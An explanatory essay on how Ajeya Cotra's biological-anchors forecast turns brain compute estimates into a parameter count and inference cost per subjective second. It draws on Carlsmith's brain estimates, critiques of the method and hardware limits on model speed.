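# Converting brain operations per second into AI inference cost per subjective second

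## The calculation and the quantities in it

For several decades, AI forecasters have tried to express the work of the human brain in arithmetic operations per second, the unit engineers use for computers. If such a figure is even roughly right, we can ask how large an artificial neural network would have to be to do the same amount of work, and how much computation it would use while running.

Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), answered both in a July 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI stands for transformative AI). Cotra takes 10^15 operations per second as enough to match the brain, allows an AI system ten times as many, and arrives at a network with about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the learned numbers that make up a neural network. This is slightly below the number of synapses (connections between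 nerve cells) in a human brain, and about 200,000 times the size of GPT-2, a language model with some 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019.

### The terms

A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on numbers in floating point format, which computers usually use to store numbers with a fractional part. In his report on brain computation for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith counts additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions as FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second of clock time. Training a network takes a certain number of FLOP, however long the job lasts, whereas the speed of a chip, or on this way of thinking a brain, is measured in FLOP/s.

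A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, Karnofsky gives the example of a network that receives a million photographs, each labelled "dog" or "cat". After each photograph, the training procedure changes the parameters slightly so that the network is more likely to give the right answer on similar pictures.

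A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. Suppose a network has a single layer that turns 1,000 input numbers into 1,000 output numbers. If every input connects to every output, the layer has a million connections, each with its own parameter. For each output, the computer multiplies every input by the parameter on its connection to that output, then adds up the products. This takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a forward pass through this layer takes about two million FLOP.

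Language models work on tokens, units of text somewhat shorter than an English word on average, and one forward pass usually yields one new token. The passes have to run one after another because, as the online essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains, the model needs all the earlier tokens before it can generate the next. The number of passes per second is therefore roughly the speed at which the model writes.

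The last term is Cotra's own. A transformative model is a single trained model which, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, she said this would mean economic growth becoming ten times faster, so that the world economy would double about every two and a half years instead of every 25. She had in mind a "virtual human", a program that could do the range of work a person can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thought such a program would be sufficient for a transformation, though not strictly necessary. The calculation uses the brain because, if such a program would be enough, the brain's computing power is some guide to how much the model needs.

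The single model is a simplification, as Cotra told Filan. Developers might achieve the same effect earlier with a collection of specialised systems, or later if they could afford the computation but lacked suitable data or training environments.

### What Cotra needed the number for

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether transformative AI could plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years, because the answer affected how much it should spend on AI risk and on what. Cotra associates an older tradition of forecasting from brain size with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, who compared the brain's computing power with the falling price of computing and expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as a brain cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. She objected that even with a powerful enough computer, someone still has to find the right program. In machine learning that means training, which costs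 far more than running the finished program for a while.

Her report therefore estimates how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and the year when a developer could afford that much. The brain figure came from Carlsmith's parallel investigation for Open Philanthropy, in which he consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods. Carlsmith estimated only the compute needed to match the brain's capabilities. Cotra added the steps from that figure to a model's size and the compute needed to run it.

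There is no agreed way to say how much computation went into "training" the brain, so Cotra set out six hypotheses and gave each a weight:

| Hypothesis | Weight | How it uses the brain figure |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | Running cost, then parameter count |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | Running cost, then parameter count |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | Running cost, then parameter count |
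| Genome | 10% | Running cost only; the parameter count comes from the size of the human genome |
| Lifetime | 5% | Multiplies brain FLOP/s by the length of a human upbringing |
| Evolution | 10% | Adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training would take more computation than any of the six predicts. "Horizon" is short for effective horizon length, which the research organisation Epoch AI describes as roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. (Epoch AI's summary gives 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one, the reverse of Cotra's own figures. The total is the same.)

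The three neural network hypotheses, which together hold 65% of the weight, use the full conversion from brain to parameter count. The genome hypothesis uses only the inference cost, so hypotheses with 75% of the weight depend on that cost. Karnofsky also says the neural network hypotheses drive most of the overall forecast.

Cotra presented all of this as provisional. On 18 September 2020 she opened the draft to comments on the forum LessWrong, in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*. She wrote that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux", and she had not yet incorporated some of the feedback.

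Cotra's central forecast of about 2050 now looks some twenty years too late, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The retrospective traces most of the error to algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Cotra had assumed an improvement of around 30% a year, and the retrospective, using Epoch AI's data, puts the actual figure at around 200%. That assumption enters the forecast after the model size does, so the accuracy of the forecast date is weak evidence for or against 3 × 10^14 parameters as a sensible size.

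### From brain to parameter count

The conversion has three steps:

F = 10 × brain FLOP/s

cost of one forward pass = F / n

P = F / (n × q) = F / r

| Symbol | Meaning | Cotra's central value |
|---|---|---|
| Brain FLOP/s | Operations per second sufficient to match the human brain | 10^15 |
| F | FLOP the model performs per subjective second | 10^16 |
| n | Forward passes per subjective second | A range only |
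| q | FLOP per parameter per forward pass | A range only |
| r | FLOP per parameter per subjective second, equal to n × q | About 30 |
| P | Number of parameters | About 3 × 10^14 |

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. For a model that runs at human speed, this is one second of clock time, so F equals the model's FLOP/s. Running the model faster raises its FLOP/s but doesn't change F.

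The first step multiplies the brain figure by ten, because the network designs of 2020 are probably less efficient than the evolved brain. The second divides the resulting budget equally among the passes the model makes in a subjective second. The third calculates how many parameters a network can have within each pass's share. The units show that the division is right, because FLOP per subjective second divided by passes per subjective second gives FLOP per pass, and dividing that by FLOP per parameter per pass gives a number of parameters.

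We can check the calculation with the small layer described earlier. If it makes three passes per subjective second at two million FLOP each, F is six million. Working backwards, dividing six million by three passes gives two million FLOP per pass, and dividing that by two FLOP per parameter gives back the million parameters. Cotra always has to work backwards because she begins with a budget and has no network to inspect. She starts from computation because she considers it more fundamental than parameter count and easier to compare across designs, from conventional programming to pure machine learning.

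With her central values, 10^16 divided by 30 is 3.3 × 10^14, which she gives as about 3 × 10^14.

Cotra gives a single value for r but only ranges for n and q. That is enough to determine the parameter count, but not the FLOP per pass. An r of 30 could describe a network that uses 30 FLOP on each parameter once per subjective second, or one that uses 3 FLOP on each parameter ten times. Both have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, but a pass takes 10^16 FLOP in the first and 10^15 in the second. A network's parameter count and FLOP per pass are fixed, but Cotra points out that the people running it can often choose how many passes it makes per second.

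### How firm each step is

Very little of the calculation rests on measurement. Biologists have estimated the number of synapses and how often they fire, and psychologists have timed human reading, speech and reactions. Programmers can count the operations in a forward pass of any existing network, so q is the best-supported quantity here, at least for existing designs. Cotra has to assume that a transformative model would resemble those designs, and she says the ratio she uses rests on "a rough empirical relationship".

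The 10^15 figure comes from an argument that Cotra summarised for Filan as roughly one operation per synapse per second, on the view that activity inside nerve cells does not add enough to change the total. She expected some people to find this too simple for so impressive an organ, and she put the uncertainty in the figure at a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The value of n also comes from an argument, based on comparisons between a network's passes and human speeds.

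The tenfold increase and the choice of 30 for r are judgements, and someone who accepted all the biology in the report could choose differently on both without being mistaken. Cotra settled on a factor of ten as her median after weighing a reason for a smaller model, that it need not do everything a person can, against a reason for a larger one, that human designs tend to be worse than evolved ones. She picked 30 from a range that spans several orders of magnitude.

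The parameter count is the result of a division, so it has the weaknesses of every earlier step. In 2020, no network of comparable size and ability existed to check it against. The count is close to the number of synapses, but this is weak support at best, because the brain figure was itself based on a synapse count.

### Why the parameter count matters

F is enough to estimate how much computation it takes to run the model. Cotra also estimates P because, in her forecast, the parameter count determines how much data the model must train on. Experience with existing networks suggests that larger ones need more examples, and she extrapolates that pattern to a transformative model.

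A larger model therefore takes more computation to train, because each subjective second of data takes more computation to process and the model needs more subjective seconds. Cotra estimates that a tenfold increase in F, which also raises the parameter count, multiplies the training computation by about a hundred.

The genome hypothesis gives an idea of how much the parameter count P alone affects training compute. Like the neural network hypotheses, it assumes that running the model takes 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, and like the long-horizon version, it assumes that the model must learn from episodes that can last for years. The main difference is that it sets P at 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome, instead of 3 × 10^14. Its median estimate for training is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The median for the long-horizon neural network hypothesis is about 10^38 FLOP, some 30,000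 times as much.

Cotra doubted that researchers could soon build a network this compact, because it would have to perform millions of operations per parameter, while ordinary designs perform between one and a hundred. She argued that if this were easy, researchers would already be doing it, because it would save them so much in training. This is a reasonable argument for staying near the ratios of existing networks, but it doesn't favor 30 over the other ratios in that range.

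Cotra named the horizon length, rather than model size, as her biggest source of uncertainty. The three neural network hypotheses share the same distribution of parameter counts, but their medians range from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP because they assume different horizon lengths.

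## The brain estimate and the tenfold increase

The conversion starts from 10^15 FLOP/s. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) concluded that this is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, which he said might be very hard to create. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

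These probabilities express his own confidence. He acknowledges that his academic background is in philosophy, that neuroscientists have reached no consensus on the question, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured lower figures than their field as a whole.

Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to match the brain, not how many operations the brain performs. His estimate doesn't assume that the brain does anything resembling a FLOP. In a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. A builder might work out that 100,000 bricks are enough to do the work of the steel, but the smallest sufficient number could be far lower. And the number of bricks "equivalent" to a steel bridge is unclear until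 someone explains what the comparison is for.

The estimate also covers only arithmetic, because Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data as fast as the arithmetic requires. Real machines often don't meet these conditions. Carlsmith reports that when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all the synapses, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

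Computers had passed 10^15 FLOP/s well before anyone could use them to match a person. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly 400 times Carlsmith's figure.

### Counting events at synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Simulating every molecule would take an enormous amount of computing power, so the hard part is deciding what to leave out. He proposes modelling only the signals that pass between cells, because a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can ignore or summarise much of what happens inside each cell.

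The main signals are spikes, brief electrical impulses that travel from one neuron (nerve cell) along a branching fibre to its synapses with other neurons. When a spike reaches a synapse, it can trigger the release of chemicals that influence whether the next neuron fires. Carlsmith treats each arrival of a spike at a synapse as one event and multiplies three quantities:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per event

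| Quantity | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per neuron per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Events per second | 10^13 | 10^15 |
| FLOP per event | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

Cotra also uses the firing rate as evidence for n, the number of forward passes per subjective second. The FLOP per event depends more on judgement than the other two quantities do. One FLOP is enough for very simple models, such as one that adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's total each time a spike arrives. Carlsmith added two orders of magnitude to allow for possible complications.

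On a logarithmic scale, 10^15 is the exact middle of this range, and assumptions that differ on every quantity in the table can lead to it. If 10^15 synapses each receive one spike per second, and each event takes one FLOP, the total is 10^15 FLOP/s. The total is the same if 10^14 synapses each receive one spike every ten seconds, and each event takes 100 FLOP.

A model must also compute when each neuron fires, for which Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. With about 10^11 neurons, that again comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. If both quantities are at the same point in their ranges, including this one at most doubles the total. The upper per-neuron value is enough to run a Hodgkin-Huxley model of each neuron, a set of equations for the electrical currents across the cell's membrane. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much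 detail unnecessary.

The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because learning changes the synapses and researchers do not know exactly how. Carlsmith thinks various models of learning would fit within the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slow and a simulation would not need to update them often. He also doubts that the brain's other forms of signalling, such as slower chemical signals and local electric fields, would add much to the total. Some of these may matter a great deal to how people think, but compared with spikes they are slower, less precise in where they act, less common or less clearly relevant to performing tasks.

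There are serious reasons to think the range is too low. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues published a deep neural network that imitates a single neuron, and Carlsmith notes that scaling up its compute could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This is 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, 10,000 times the top of his range. The total would also rise if a model had to update every synapse at regular intervals, even when no spike had arrived. For example, updating 10^15 synapses every millisecond would require 10^18 updates per second.

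Other considerations suggest a lower figure. Neurons are noisy, and many seem to duplicate each other's work, so modelling each one separately may be wasteful. The brain also had to fit in a skull, grow from a compact genome and run on little energy, and it could evolve only through changes to earlier brains. An engineer without those constraints might do the same work with less computation.

Carlsmith adds that similar methods overestimate the capacity of human-made computers. A processor builds each FLOP out of many simpler logic operations, so simulating the circuit piece by piece would take many FLOP to reproduce one. If the same is true of brains, an estimate based on counting synaptic events could be much too high.

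Overall, he finds the arguments that less than 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is enough more convincing than the arguments that more is needed. He also notes that it is generally easier to show that a given amount of compute is enough than to show that anything smaller would fail.

### Three other ways to estimate it

Carlsmith's other methods give a much wider spread of results.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
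|---|---|---|
| Functional (retina) | Hans Moravec's estimate for detecting edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional (retina) | Deep networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional (visual cortex) | An image classifier | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | The brain's energy use and the physics of erasing information | About 7 × 10^21 as an approximate ceiling |
| Communication | Comparison with a V100 chip | 10^14 or less |
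| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The functional method starts with the computation a computer needs to roughly do the job of one part of the brain, then scales it up to the whole brain. For the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, the scaling factor ranges from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one scales by mass, energy use, number of neurons or something else. Moravec, a roboticist, assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Deep networks capture more of this behaviour, though they may use far more computation than the task requires.

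The calculation for the visual cortex, the region of the brain that processes what we see, starts from an image classifier called EfficientNet-B2, which needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures per second, so running the classifier at that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumes that reaching full human accuracy would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s. He also assumes that this kind of recognition uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity, which gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls his values for both assumptions "very made-up", and changing either would change the result substantially.

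The limit method estimates a ceiling from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts or so could perform about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s before reaching that limit, or about 10^19 if it used today's circuit designs for multiplication. The ceiling is not strict, because a system can in theory carry out complicated computations while erasing very few bits, so matching the brain could require more FLOP/s than the limit allows. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were still confident that the true requirement is far below the limit, and he thinks it unlikely to be above it.

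The communication method is the least developed. It estimates how much computation the brain can do from the rate at which signals move around it. Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain's capacity for communication was about the same as a V100's, or somewhat worse. The V100 is an NVIDIA chip that performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts compared the brain with eight supercomputers and got a figure at least a hundred times higher. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate.

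Several of these results fall near 10^15, but the methods share some inputs. AI Impacts, for instance, measured the brain's communication by counting spikes arriving at synapses, and Carlsmith uses the same quantity in his main estimate, so an error in the firing rate would affect both. The visual cortex estimate relies less on synapse counts, but its loose assumptions allow a wide range of answers. Carlsmith treats it as only weak evidence that his main range is not far too low.

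### Why Cotra multiplied by ten

Cotra defines the brain's computing power by imagining that evolution ran again with every neuron in every animal replaced by a set of small processors. The brain's computing power is the amount of computation those processors would have to do for human-level intelligence to emerge over a similar period. Drawing heavily on Carlsmith, she estimated this at roughly 10^13 to 10^16 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^15 and a long tail of higher values.

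Cotra then goes beyond Carlsmith's claims by assuming that, before considering other evidence, we should expect a transformative model to perform roughly as many FLOP per subjective second as the human brain. She adjusts this for how sophisticated the neural networks of 2020 appeared to be. Carlsmith estimates how much compute would be enough "given the right software", which could be a program nobody knows how to write, while Cotra needs to know how much would be enough for the kind of network researchers could already build and train.

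Without an adjustment, someone making the estimate in 1980 would have started from the same brain and reached the same 10^15. That would imply that four decades of research had made no difference to how much computation an AI system needs. The adjustment is meant to fix this by tying the estimate to the methods of a particular year.

To decide how large the increase should be, Cotra drew on an informal survey by one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers comparing human inventions with their biological counterparts. A dialysis machine, averaged over a week, uses a few hundred times as much energy as the survey's rough guess for a kidney. Solar panels convert sunlight slightly more efficiently than leaves do, but take thousands of times as long to recoup what went into making them. The brain was first estimated to perform about 300 times as many FLOP per watt as a V100, but corrections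 narrowed the gap to between 10 and 100 times. Across the survey, human designs typically needed 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass for the same performance.

Cotra also compared AI systems with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computation. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II, uses about as much as a honeybee's brain, and she found it reasonable to call the two about equally sophisticated. The language model GPT-3 uses somewhat more, and she thought it could count as more sophisticated than a bee. This evidence suggests that human-designed systems need little or no more computation than comparable brains, but it is hard to interpret. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked "Impressive at what?" in his 2022 review *Biological Anchors*, because bees and AlphaStar do such different things.

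More general arguments seemed to Cotra to cancel out. Evolution had a very long time to improve the brain, while engineers can plan ahead and copy what evolution found. The transformative model would have an easier job, though, because it only has to be good at the work people do now, whereas evolution shaped the brain for many other demands. She guessed that this lowers the requirement by about an order of magnitude.

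After weighing all this, she raised the median tenfold, from 10^15 to 10^16. She also added two orders of magnitude to the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the possible values are. If the distribution were bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, at least about a third of the probability would lie outside the range from 10^14 to 10^18. The median is therefore much less certain than its use in later calculations might suggest.

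### An adjustment that hardly depends on the date

In 2026 David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, raised a problem with the comparison between human and natural designs. According to *Open Thread 422*, which quotes his comment, Cotra estimated that human designs were "~2.5 OOM worse" (orders of magnitude) than the brain, give or take one. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of the examples behind this figure, such as dialysis machines and solar panels, have little to do with the machine learning algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same penalty 20 years earlier or later. Alexander found the point interesting and asked readers whether everyone had missed it.

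The figure of 2.5 orders of magnitude is larger than the one order of magnitude Cotra finally added. It is probably what she concluded from the comparison with nature alone, before she allowed for the model's easier task and the evidence from bees.

Schneider-Joseph's criticism seems right. The adjustment was supposed to reflect how good AI methods were in 2020, but most of the evidence for it would hardly change as those methods improved. The V100 is a partial exception, since chips get better. By the survey's figures, it performs several thousand times as many FLOP per watt as a computer processor from 2000. But a more efficient chip only runs the same program with less energy, and the program still takes the same number of FLOP. The comparisons with animals do depend on the AI systems of the time, but they are the vaguest evidence Cotra used.

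The missing date matters because Cotra's forecast assumes that better algorithms will reduce the computation needed from 2020 onwards. If the starting value does not describe the methods of 2020 specifically, there is no particular reason to begin the reduction in that year. The reduction could just as reasonably start in 2010, in which case ten years of progress should already have lowered the value by 2020.

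Researchers disagree about how brains and machines compare in energy efficiency. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, write that brains use orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems to learn and adapt over a lifetime. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) questions the popular view that natural intelligence is still more efficient at similar tasks. A modern AI chip draws hundreds of watts and the brain only tens, but the paper treats that comparison as incomplete and examines efficiency per token. A chip that draws 20 times the brain's power still uses less energy per word if it writes 100 times as fast. Energy per word depends on the hardware as well as the program, so settling this dispute would not tell us how many FLOP a transformative model needs.

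### Whether the brain is a guide to machines at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the whole approach. In a 2021 essay, he argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that we can infer little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. As an analogy, he pointed out that although the brain runs on about 20 watts, nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

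The comparison is a little unfair to Carlsmith, because most of his work goes into estimating how many FLOP it would take to reproduce what a synapse or neuron does. He did not simply assume that a unit of brain activity is worth a FLOP. But his figure is for a program that performs as the brain does, and Cotra applies it to a network that learns by a different process and may solve problems differently. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against Cotra's use of the figure. Carlsmith's argument doesn't show that a network of 2020 design would perform like a brain just because it had ten times the brain's computing budget.

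The strength of the objection depends partly on how similar the two kinds of system turn out to be. There is some evidence of similarity in vision. Carlsmith notes that deep networks trained to classify images were among the best available predictors of activity in the visual cortex, and that they detect some of the same features. But the networks also make mistakes that people don't, and vision is only one of the abilities a transformative model would need.

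Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. As *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out, no such shift had occurred by early 2026, and the relationship between computation and performance had mostly held. This supports Cotra's decision to extrapolate from existing methods. It is much weaker evidence that the brain was the right starting point, because larger networks could keep improving predictably whether human-level performance took 10^14 or 10^18 FLOP per subjective second.

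Karnofsky defended the method in a reply to Yudkowsky. He thought much of the criticism targeted assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly does not make about how developers will build transformative AI. He treated the estimate as a loose bound, so in his view the brain figure doesn't have to describe how a future system will work. If a known approach would succeed with a certain amount of computation, researchers who find a better one will need less.

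This is a reasonable way to use Carlsmith's figure, which he offered as an amount that is probably enough. It fits Cotra's 10^16 less well, because that is her median, meaning she gives an even chance that the true requirement is higher. A loose bound is also of limited use for calculating model size, because dividing an upper limit on F by r gives only an upper limit on the parameter count, while Cotra's forecast uses the result as a central estimate.

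*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply published on LessWrong after Alexander's retrospective, argues that Yudkowsky was right about the method. It says that estimating the computation needed for human-level AI is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It adds that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who praised her model, replaced its biological estimates with his own in his version.

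We cannot settle the matter from the forecast's track record. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, effective training computation, which accounts for both more computing power and better algorithms, has grown about 10.7-fold per year, while Cotra's assumptions implied about 3.6-fold. If F were ten times higher, training would need a hundred times more computation, which would take less than four years of growth at her rate and about two at the faster one. A tenfold error in F could easily go unnoticed among the forecast's other errors.

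## What a subjective second is

The model's budget of 10^16 FLOP covers one subjective second, the time an AI takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Interpreting the budget therefore requires knowing how much data that is. Cotra gives the example of reading, which Epoch AI quotes in its summary. People read about three or four words of non-technical text per second, so one subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process three or four words.

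Now suppose the model uses 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as the human brain, but also reads 3,000 to 4,000 words per second. It gets through 1,000 subjective seconds in every second of clock time, so it performs about as many FLOP per subjective second as a person does:

F = FLOP/s ÷ subjective seconds per second of clock time

The table works this out for several cases, taking the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s and a reading speed of 3.5 words per second.

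| Case | FLOP/s | Words per second | Subjective seconds per clock second | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's example | 10^18 | 3,500 | 1,000 | 10^15 |
| Same model, hardware ten times slower | 10^17 | 350 | 100 | 10^15 |
| Same model at human speed | 10^15 | 3.5 | 1 | 10^15 |
| A model that needs 1,000 times as much computation per word | 10^18 | 3.5 | 1 | 10^18 |

Faster hardware raises the FLOP/s and the reading speed by the same factor, so F stays the same. In the first three rows, the model uses about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per word, however quickly it reads. F changes only in the last row, where the program needs more computation for the same text. Because F doesn't depend on hardware speed, it is suitable for a comparison with the brain, whose speed nobody can change.

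### How fast a model can run

Cotra assumes human speed when she calculates the parameter count. Researchers can otherwise choose the number of passes per second of clock time, and she says in a footnote that she expects training under the long-horizon hypothesis to need thousands of passes per second. That hypothesis assumes a horizon length of 10^6 to 10^9 subjective seconds. A horizon of 10^9 subjective seconds would take about 32 years at human speed and 12 days at 1,000 times human speed. Running more copies at once would not shorten an episode in which each step depends on the one before.

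A chip's clock speed is a poor guide to whether this is possible. Some people conclude that AI systems think many orders of magnitude faster than humans because an AI chip's clock ticks about a billion times per second, while synapses typically fire between one and 100 times. But no useful computation finishes in a single tick, as *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out. On NVIDIA's A100 chip, any matrix multiplication (most of a network's arithmetic) takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and one that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100. A typical language model needs about 200 of these in sequence, so a pass takes about 20 milliseconds, which allows 50 tokens per second.

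Operators can go faster if they use the chips less efficiently, but they then run into the speed of the memory. To generate each token, a chip has to read all of the model's parameters at least once. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the resulting limit as a division:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the parameters in memory

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from memory per second. A recent phone reads about 77 gigabytes per second, so a model that takes up four gigabytes can generate at most 19 tokens per second on it. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) makes the same calculation for a model with seven billion parameters on an A100 and gets about 145 tokens per second. The A100's arithmetic units could handle around 10,000 tokens per second, but they are idle most of the time while the chip reads from memory.

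Operators can also split a model across many chips, which read different parts of it at the same time. The chips then have to exchange results within every layer. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, modelled this for Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters. Going from 8 chips to 128 raised its maximum speed from 86 tokens per second to 776, a ninefold gain from 16 times the hardware. They found that future hardware could exceed 2,000 tokens per second for a single user, but that 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter inputs or new algorithms. Their calculation leaves out software delays. Actual services were slower in 2024. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, cites figures showing that the fastest provider using NVIDIA chips that year reached about 150 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model.

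Erdil also shows that adding chips beyond a certain number makes a model slower. His formula gives a rough maximum speed for a network of the size Cotra predicts. If the network has 3 × 10^14 parameters of two bytes each, arranged in 100 layers, and each chip reads four terabytes per second, the maximum is about 12 passes per second, using around 5,000 chips.

This is probably too low, because there are faster ways to connect so many chips than the formula assumes. But the formula includes four exchanges per layer, or 400 per pass. At 1,000 passes per second, each exchange would have to finish in 2.5 microseconds, even if reading the parameters took no time, and Erdil estimates that sending data from one chip to the next takes about one microsecond. On hardware like this, a network of Cotra's size that uses every parameter in every pass could run at something like human speed, but it could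 not make the thousands of passes per second that she expects long-horizon training to need. That is a practical problem for the long-horizon hypothesis, but it doesn't affect F.

Below these limits, operators choose the speed for commercial reasons. According to *Human-Less LLM Serving*, interactive services typically aim for 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 to 20 tokens per second. Slower targets let operators serve more users at once on the same chips.

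### Clock time, work and felt experience

A subjective second measures how much a model produces, which can differ from how much useful human work it does. A model that writes 20 words in a second produces as much text as an advanced typist does in ten seconds. If half of that text is useless, the model has still produced ten seconds' worth of text but has done only five seconds' worth of the typist's job.

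Chess programs show the opposite problem. In the discussion below *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one participant recalls that in 1997 chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best human players only if they had orders of magnitude more time. The program and the grandmaster work with the same data, starting from the same position and producing one move, but the program needs far more steps to reach a move of equal quality.

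Cotra's definition of a subjective second is only about data, so it doesn't imply that the model experiences time passing. In research on animals, by contrast, the subjective experience of time means how fast time seems to pass for the animal, which matters to people comparing how much different animals suffer. We can calculate that a model gets through 1,000 subjective seconds per real second without deciding whether it is conscious, and if it is conscious, the calculation doesn't show how long each real second feels to it.

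### How much data a person processes in a second

The definition assumes that a person processes a certain amount of data in one second. Neuroscientists have measured this amount in several ways, and their results differ by a factor of about 100 million.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements from the better part of a century and concluded that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Their standard example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute:

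2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the typist is in effect choosing among roughly 1,000 strings of letters to produce in the next second.

The fingers do not seem to limit the typist. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder took about 5.5 seconds to study the cube, which has about 2^65 possible arrangements. That is about 12 bits per second, even though the player was mostly looking rather than moving their fingers.

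Zheng and Meister estimate that the six million cones (light-sensitive cells) in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. They estimate that the senses take in about 10^8 times as much information as behaviour uses, and call this ratio the "sifting number".

| What is measured | Bits per second | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Cones in one eye | 1.6 × 10^9 | Zheng and Meister |
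| Optic nerve | Up to 10^8 | Zheng and Meister |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 | Zheng and Meister |
| Listening to English | 13 | Zheng and Meister |
| Typing English | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Memorising binary digits | 5 | Zheng and Meister |

Even these estimates are uncertain. *The restless brain* gives only about 10^6 bits per second for the signals leaving the retina, a hundredth of Zheng and Meister's upper figure for the optic nerve, and only 10^4 for those reaching the input layer of the visual cortex.

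The low figures for behaviour depend on deciding in advance which differences matter. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. For someone playing the piano, the force would matter. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates.

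Zheng and Meister discuss whether the brain might absorb much more from the senses without our noticing. They consider experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their visual cortex partly reorganised itself to match. They calculate that the kittens acquired only about two bits, even if they learned the new range of angles perfectly. This suggests that the brain keeps very little of what reaches the eye, but it still has to process the rest to discard it. The definition of a subjective second refers to data processed, so the low rate of learning doesn't justify leaving out the discarded data.

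### Cases where the definition is unclear

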